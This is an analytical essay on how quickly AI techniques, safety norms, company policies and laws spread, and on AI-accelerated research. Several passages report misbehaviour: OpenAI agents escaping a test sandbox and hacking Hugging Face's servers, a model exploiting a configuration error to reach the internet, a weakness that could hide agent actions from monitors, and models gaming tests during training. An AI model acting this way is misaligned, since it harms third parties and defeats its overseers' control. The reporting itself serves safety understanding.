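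Some developers apply Muon to the router in a mixture-of-experts model and others don't. Hernanz compared six model reports and found that only one gave reasons for its choice and none included data comparing the options. AI developers can therefore adopt practices before published evidence supports them, especially after one company has shown that a method doesn't fail in a very large training run.

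Larger budgets helped this idea spread mainly by making a saving of 10% worth pursuing. The idea came from a contest that anyone with a few rented chips could enter, and the first company to risk using it in a very large training run was far from the richest.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Companies can also match a rival's results without using the same methods. Epoch AI measures how long this takes by comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones such as GPT and Claude. In November 2024 it estimated that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind on individual benchmarks and about 15 months behind in training compute. In October 2025, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it put the average lag at about three months.

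The two estimates use different measures, so they don't show that the gap shrank fivefold. More recent scores are consistent with a lag of a few months. Kimi K3, an open model, came out in July 2026 with a score that the best closed models had already passed four or five months earlier. An error of two points in that score would shift the estimated lag by nearly two months.

The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because closed developers test models for weeks or months before releasing them, and some open developers may train on the outputs of closed models. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Even so, R1 took about as long to match o1 as Kimi K3 took to match the closed models of early 2026, so it is reasonable to expect a lag of about half a year after a leader publicly shows that something works.

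Refinements can spread just as quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a version of Muon that handles each part of the attention mechanism separately, and notes that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had also found it better. The three companies are Chinese rivals, but they all publish their methods, which makes copying much easier.

### What secrecy hides

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so the table may date their adoption of new techniques too late. GPT-4 is the most important example. Schiestle and Imbrie recount that after its release in March 2023, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. Many believed it was a mixture-of-experts model. If so, OpenAI, the leading developer, was already using the technique when it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two years before the technique became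 routine among companies that disclose their methods.

Secrecy can also make a lag look too short. In November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1, news organisations reported that the company had made progress on a reasoning project called Q*. A lag counted from o1's release leaves out that earlier work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some important AI papers for six months. If Google uses a method immediately and publishes it six months later, its measured lag is negative, and rivals that adopt the method soon after publication appear six months faster than if the lag were counted from discovery.

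Ready-made tables of adoption lags also contain errors. gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas* lists dozens of techniques with their original papers and first commercial uses. The fastest adoption it lists is 583 days, for Meta's use of YaRN, a method of handling longer texts, in Llama 4. But DeepSeek had used YaRN in a commercial model in May 2024, about nine months after the paper. Muon also beat the listed record, reaching Kimi K2 in seven months.

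The atlas's slowest case, nine years for mixture-of-experts, measures the time to the release of one Kimi model, long after others had adopted the technique. The atlas also dates RLHF from OpenAI's March 2022 paper and lists the 2017 work as a separate technique. OpenAI had already put the models described in the 2022 paper into its product that January, so the lag is minus two months from that paper or more than four years from the 2017 one. The atlas is useful for finding papers, but its lags are unsuitable for a base rate.

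### Tools spread faster than training methods

Developers risk much less by adopting a tool than by adopting a technique that requires retraining a model. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside software and data. A common format reduces the number of connectors needed to link ten applications to twenty tools from as many as 200 to 30, one for each application and each tool.

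OpenAI announced support for Anthropic's protocol in March 2025 and Google followed in April, so Anthropic's two largest rivals had accepted the standard within five months of its release. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. By Anthropic's own count, there were more than 10,000 active public servers (the programs that offer tools through the protocol) and 97 million monthly downloads of the software for building them. The download figure greatly overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

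A strong backer doesn't guarantee that a tool will become standard. OpenAI launched plugins, its system for connecting ChatGPT to outside services, in March 2023, when it was the clear market leader, and closed it about a year later. A shared format becomes more valuable as others adopt it, so it tends either to spread quickly or to disappear.

AI coding tools have also spread quickly inside the companies that make them. Every figure in this table is self-reported.

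| Company | Date of figure | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2024 | 50% of characters |
| Google | October 2024 | More than 25% of new code |
| Google | April 2025 | Well over 30% of new code |
| Google | February 2026 | About 50% of code |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | 90%, according to its chief executive |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 90% of contributions |

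Google's share appears to halve in the middle of 2024 because the company changed what it was counting. The June figure compared the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions with those they typed, and left out pasted code. Anthropic's two figures are almost the same although its models improved a lot in the nearly one year between them, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have been using a looser definition. He had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. According to later company figures, that has happened at Anthropic but not at Google.

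Judging by these figures, programmers' habits can change within one or two years, even at a company as large as Google, where engineers still review AI-written code. Google had a larger budget than Anthropic but moved more slowly, probably because it has far more engineers and a huge amount of existing code.

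## How fast safety norms, company rules and laws change

Safety practices could spread much more slowly than training methods, even among the same few AI developers. A better optimiser can spread among them in about a year because it saves them money. A safety rule usually adds expense or delay, and a company that follows one alone may fall behind its rivals.

Many scholars of technology law expect institutions to change more slowly than technology, which they call the pacing problem. David Collingridge explained it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that AI already moves too fast for institutions to keep up.

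Others expect faster change, because the most capable models are trained by only a few companies, whose leaders could change course within weeks if something alarmed them. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments. Researchers largely respected the halt, and the US government issued guidelines within two years.

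Companies can adopt a rule without following it. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them, and gave an average score of 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights without saying so, but outsiders then can't check whether it kept its commitment, so they can't rely on it.

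### From model cards to system cards

In October 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card would describe what the model was for, how the developer had tested it and how its accuracy differed between groups of people. One of their example cards covered a program that detects smiles and gave separate error rates by age and sex.

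"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed in October 2018 that developers publish a short document with each model, describing its intended uses and test results. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022 it released a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2, which also covered the safeguards around the model. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 ran to about 60 pages and described tests by outside experts. By early 2024 Anthropic and Google were also publishing such documents with their main models, so the practice took about five years to become routine at the leading companies. California has required large developers to publish much of the same information since January 2026, a little over seven years after the proposal.

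Companies still skip or delay model cards when they are in a hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

Smaller developers follow the norm less closely. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 75,000 models available in 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half had a model card, and developers often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation.

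The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 41 | 95 (IBM) |

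The average score rose by 21 points in seven months and then lost most of the gain. Changes in method affected both figures. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and many disclosed things they had never published. For the third, the researchers revised the questions, which makes the fall look larger than it was. But some companies' scores probably fell too far for the new questions to explain. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Meta had published a long technical report on Llama 3 but none on Llama 4. Companies can evidently become more open within months when researchers press them, and more secretive again almost as fast.

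### Company safety policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause training under the policy if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

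Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined them. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, up from three before Seoul. A deadline and some diplomatic pressure had quadrupled the number in under a year, but eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline. xAI met it only with a draft, and published the final version after six months instead of the three it had promised.

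Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect 27 months after Anthropic's first policy, which is very fast for legislation, partly because legislators could copy what companies already did.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its safety framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy. Under the new one, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The original pledge to pause had lasted 29 months.

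Anthropic had a serious argument for the change, which was that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. But rivals are usually within about half a year of the best models, so a promise that lapses whenever they are close will rarely constrain the company. OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

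The less demanding parts of these policies have lasted better. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders.

It can also be hard to tell whether a company has followed its policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could act autonomously for long periods.

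### Safety methods that reached users within months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. One of the model's new safeguards, constitutional classifiers, came from a paper in which the company's researchers had described the method on 31 January, less than four months earlier.

A classifier here is a separate model that screens conversations. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate many examples of each. They rephrased the examples in other languages and in the styles people use to trick models. They then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check answers as the model writes them, so that the second can stop a harmful answer partway through.

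In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took about 24% more compute. Anthropic accepted this increase because its own policy required either better safeguards or a delayed release.

Inoculation prompting spread even faster. Models in reinforcement learning sometimes cheat, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A model that learns to cheat can also become dishonest in unrelated situations. To prevent this, developers add an instruction during training that says cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still cheat, but it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. The developers remove the instruction before anyone uses the model.

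Two groups published the method in early October 2025. On 21 November, Anthropic reported that the method cut the spread of bad behaviour by 75–90% in its experiments, and that the company was already using it to train Claude. The lag between publication and reported use was under seven weeks. Some of the researchers worked with Anthropic, so the company probably knew about the method before publication, which would make the true lag longer.

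Both methods were unusually easy to put into practice. The same company did the research and trained the model, and inoculation prompting requires little more than adding a line of text. By contrast, a company can hold back a working method indefinitely if releasing it would drive away customers. OpenAI built a tool that watermarks ChatGPT's writing with a hidden statistical pattern that software can recognise. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool was 99.9% effective and had been ready for about a year, but OpenAI hadn't released it. An OpenAI survey had found that nearly 30% of users would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't.

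### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI's largest public commitment to safety research is the clearest case of a company quickly adopting a rule and then not following it. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

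The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% referred to a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7× a year since late 2022. If its capacity grew as fast, the promised amount would have been about 5% of the total after one year and 1.5% after two. OpenAI could also spread that amount over four years, which made it hard to show at any given time that the company was behind.

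Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had existed for ten months. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI never gave the team the promised share and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams and has continued to publish safety research. But the budget commitment disappeared within a year, and no outsider had the right to check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

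### Training pauses after the Hugging Face attack

Companies can change faster after a shock than they do by following plans. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Four weeks later, on 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

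The second pause came almost at once, in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a typo that dropped a digit.

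During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access from frontier training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI then closed. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the error in February without realising it was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version, so users still had the flaw.

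The outside evidence on these repairs is incomplete. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

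These pauses show that an alarmed company can stop within days, because a few executives can give the order and later withdraw it. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total and set back progress only a little. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, stopping all progress for that long would lose about one point. OpenAI stopped only part of its work and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A halt of several months would be a much harder test, and nobody has tried one.

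### Promises to let evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked companies to let evaluators disclose what access they received.

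Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already ran a joint business group, the kind of tie the letter advises against. METR is a better fit because it accepts no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced, 33 days after the promise, that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

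OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of agents | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
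| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and source code that outsiders rarely can. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

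Employees have much wider access than the evaluators do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

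Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI responded, as reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the access still isn't like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a fair case that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September but plausibly satisfy the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House later that month, which asks only for independent assessment.

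Anthropic's promise is also largely untested. In a separate review, begun before the pledge and published in November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details would have shown others how to go faster. He may be right, but without them readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also couldn't examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*), which is the same question on which the Superalignment promise failed.

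### A proposed limit on perplexity

A coordinated slowdown would require much more of companies than admitting evaluators. On 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Eleven weeks later, on 22 November, he proposed a way to coordinate such slowdowns.

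Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and its logarithm is the loss that scaling laws describe. OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

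Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until their monitoring of AI behaviour met a stated milestone. They would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. cash.ch's *OpenAI-Chefwissenschaftler schlägt gemeinsame Grenzen für KI vor* reports that Altman supports seeking agreement on common limits. But Pachocki named no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so companies have no definite terms to accept or refuse.

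Comparing companies' scores would take some work. OpenAI measured its scores on a private collection of its own code, and developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, if one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the second looks worse even though both have a total loss of 80. An outside body could solve much of this by testing every model on the same text and comparing total losses.

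Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that part is easy and worry more about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also keep improving models through post-training, which the limit doesn't cover. They could save up better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it.

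Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay provides time and companies could improve a weak standard later. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki doesn't specify. For now the proposal is an idea with a prominent backer. OpenAI produced it quickly, but that is little evidence that companies will soon slow down together, especially since Anthropic has just taken on public shareholders.

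### How long laws take

Legislation varies more in speed than the pacing problem suggests. The table counts from a bill's introduction to the date its main duties apply.

| Law | Proposed | Approved | Duties apply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
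| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months, and 7 years 3 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois, AI in employment | February 2023 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 2 years 11 months |
| Illinois, AI in therapy | Early 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | About 7 months |

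The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, written before ChatGPT existed, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these rules during negotiations, and the rules took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later, in August 2026.

The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, have taken much longer. They were due to apply from August 2026, with another year for AI in products such as medical devices. But standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it postponed. The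 amendment took eight months to enter into force, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

California looks faster partly because SB 53 was its second attempt. Legislators introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from the first bill, California took 23 months and got a weaker law that relies mainly on disclosure.

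New York's legislature passed a bill regulating frontier AI developers in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it. The changes brought the bill closer to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In both states, companies' objections weakened the rules more than they delayed them.

The two Illinois laws show how much a law's subject affects how soon it takes effect. The therapy law forbids AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy on its own, and took effect as soon as the governor signed it. It restricts a narrow practice in a field where the state already licensed therapists. The employment law bars AI that discriminates against workers. It affects employers across the state, and legislators gave them almost 17 months to prepare.

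Governments can move faster still with laws they already have. On 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than modern AI. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices the suit challenges. OpenAI answers that every major laboratory has the same problem. The suit may take years to decide.

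A law can take effect and still change very little. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers who use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote to commission an annual bias audit and publish the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues then checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may have broken no rule, because the law covers only software that substantially replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17.

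## Whether AI-assisted research is breaking the historical rate

People did nearly all the research behind the recorded rates of progress. AI now writes most of the code at some frontier developers. If it also shortens the time to the next result, past rates will understate future progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that models still often fail at tasks that would take the companies' staff less than an hour.

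### The feedback loop

A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. The developer then uses those methods to train the next model, which is better at research and finds further improvements. This cycle can be fast because a company can use a new model for research almost as soon as it exists.

A feedback loop alone doesn't make progress accelerate. Chip designers have long used computers to design better chips, yet their industry still needed ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, works out how strong the loop has to be for progress to accelerate. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute.

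Their condition extends the Jones model, in which earlier discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to find. It uses three elasticities:

- **a** is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the discovery of further improvements.
- **b** is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on a model's capability.
- **c** is the effect of a model's capability on the discovery of further improvements.

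Acceleration sustains itself when a + b × c is greater than 1. If a and b are both 0.5 and c is 0.6, the total is 0.8. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then raises the flow of new improvements by only 74%, so percentage growth slows. If c rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and percentage growth speeds up.

A company could therefore automate all its research and still see progress fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than its models' ability to find them. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The three elasticities can also change over time, so an acceleration could start and then end.

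### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at roughly 9% since coding agents came out.

The 9% figure comes from comparing reports of how much AI speeds up engineers with how much models have improved. If productivity gains compound at 9% per ECI point, productivity doubles about every eight points. At 15%, it doubles about every five. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so at 9% research productivity would double about every seven months. A self-sustaining acceleration would require it to double about every four months.

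The estimate is probably too high for research as a whole, since engineers' reports mostly concern coding. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the effect on research from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. His calculation depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because engineers have less reason to keep code short when a model writes it.

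The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effective compute grows 50× a year while the ECI rises 14 points, each point takes about 32% more effective compute. With a fixed stock of chips, that increase has to come entirely from better algorithms. In the Jones model, productivity must then rise by a factor of 1.32 to the power β to keep up, which is a gain of about 9% with the β of 0.32 that *GATE* uses and about 32% with Ho and Whitfill's average of 1.01. AI research has already reached the threshold if the lower β is right, but is less than a third of the way there if the higher one is.

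Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that the return per point has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. They also warn that models might improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimising training code, without getting much better at the broad range of work the rest of the economy pays for.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

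The best outside evidence on whether progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

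METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and compared the year since October 2025 with the period before it.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same estimate under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
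| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks sped up to 1.9 times the earlier rate, so that it made about as much progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only statistical error within one method of analysis. Other defensible methods give results ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier rate.

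The 1.4 figure is the hardest to interpret. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores a better guide to real progress.

A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from closing the gap with the leaders. xAI and Meta also improved much faster than the frontier while they were behind it. Meanwhile, the best public ECI score has stayed on its earlier trend.

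But public scores would miss a recent acceleration. Anthropic finished training three of the models that METR examined between July and October 2026 and hadn't released them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

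The earlier rate is also an unreliable baseline. METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The rate had also changed once before, when developers learned to train models to reason. Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. That speedup was at least as large as the one METR measured, and it came from a new training method at a time when models could do far less research. A doubling of the rate therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

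### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by scaling training compute faster than before.

That leaves other things money can buy, including staff, data and computing power for experiments. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so it could afford more of each. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR's guess deserves more weight than theirs because METR has seen internal figures that outside economists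 haven't, though readers can't check that guess because of Anthropic's redactions.

Anthropic's employees give far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had put the gain at about half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of answering them accurately. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down.

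Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company would move less than 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish. If labour makes up a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, then 12 times the labour gives 2.3 times the pace. That is close to METR's estimate, but both numbers are unreliable, so the match may be luck.

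Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of its research pace due to AI as a warning threshold. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it had plausibly passed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

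METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a rule that depends on it leaves the company free to decide when the rule applies. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy (ETV Bharat reprints his statement).

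### Task data from OpenAI and Google

Benchmark scores can rise quickly while models remain unreliable at everyday research. In September, OpenAI published data on how often its models complete real internal tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google released similar figures for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam used these data to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and by faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives much longer tasks, about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

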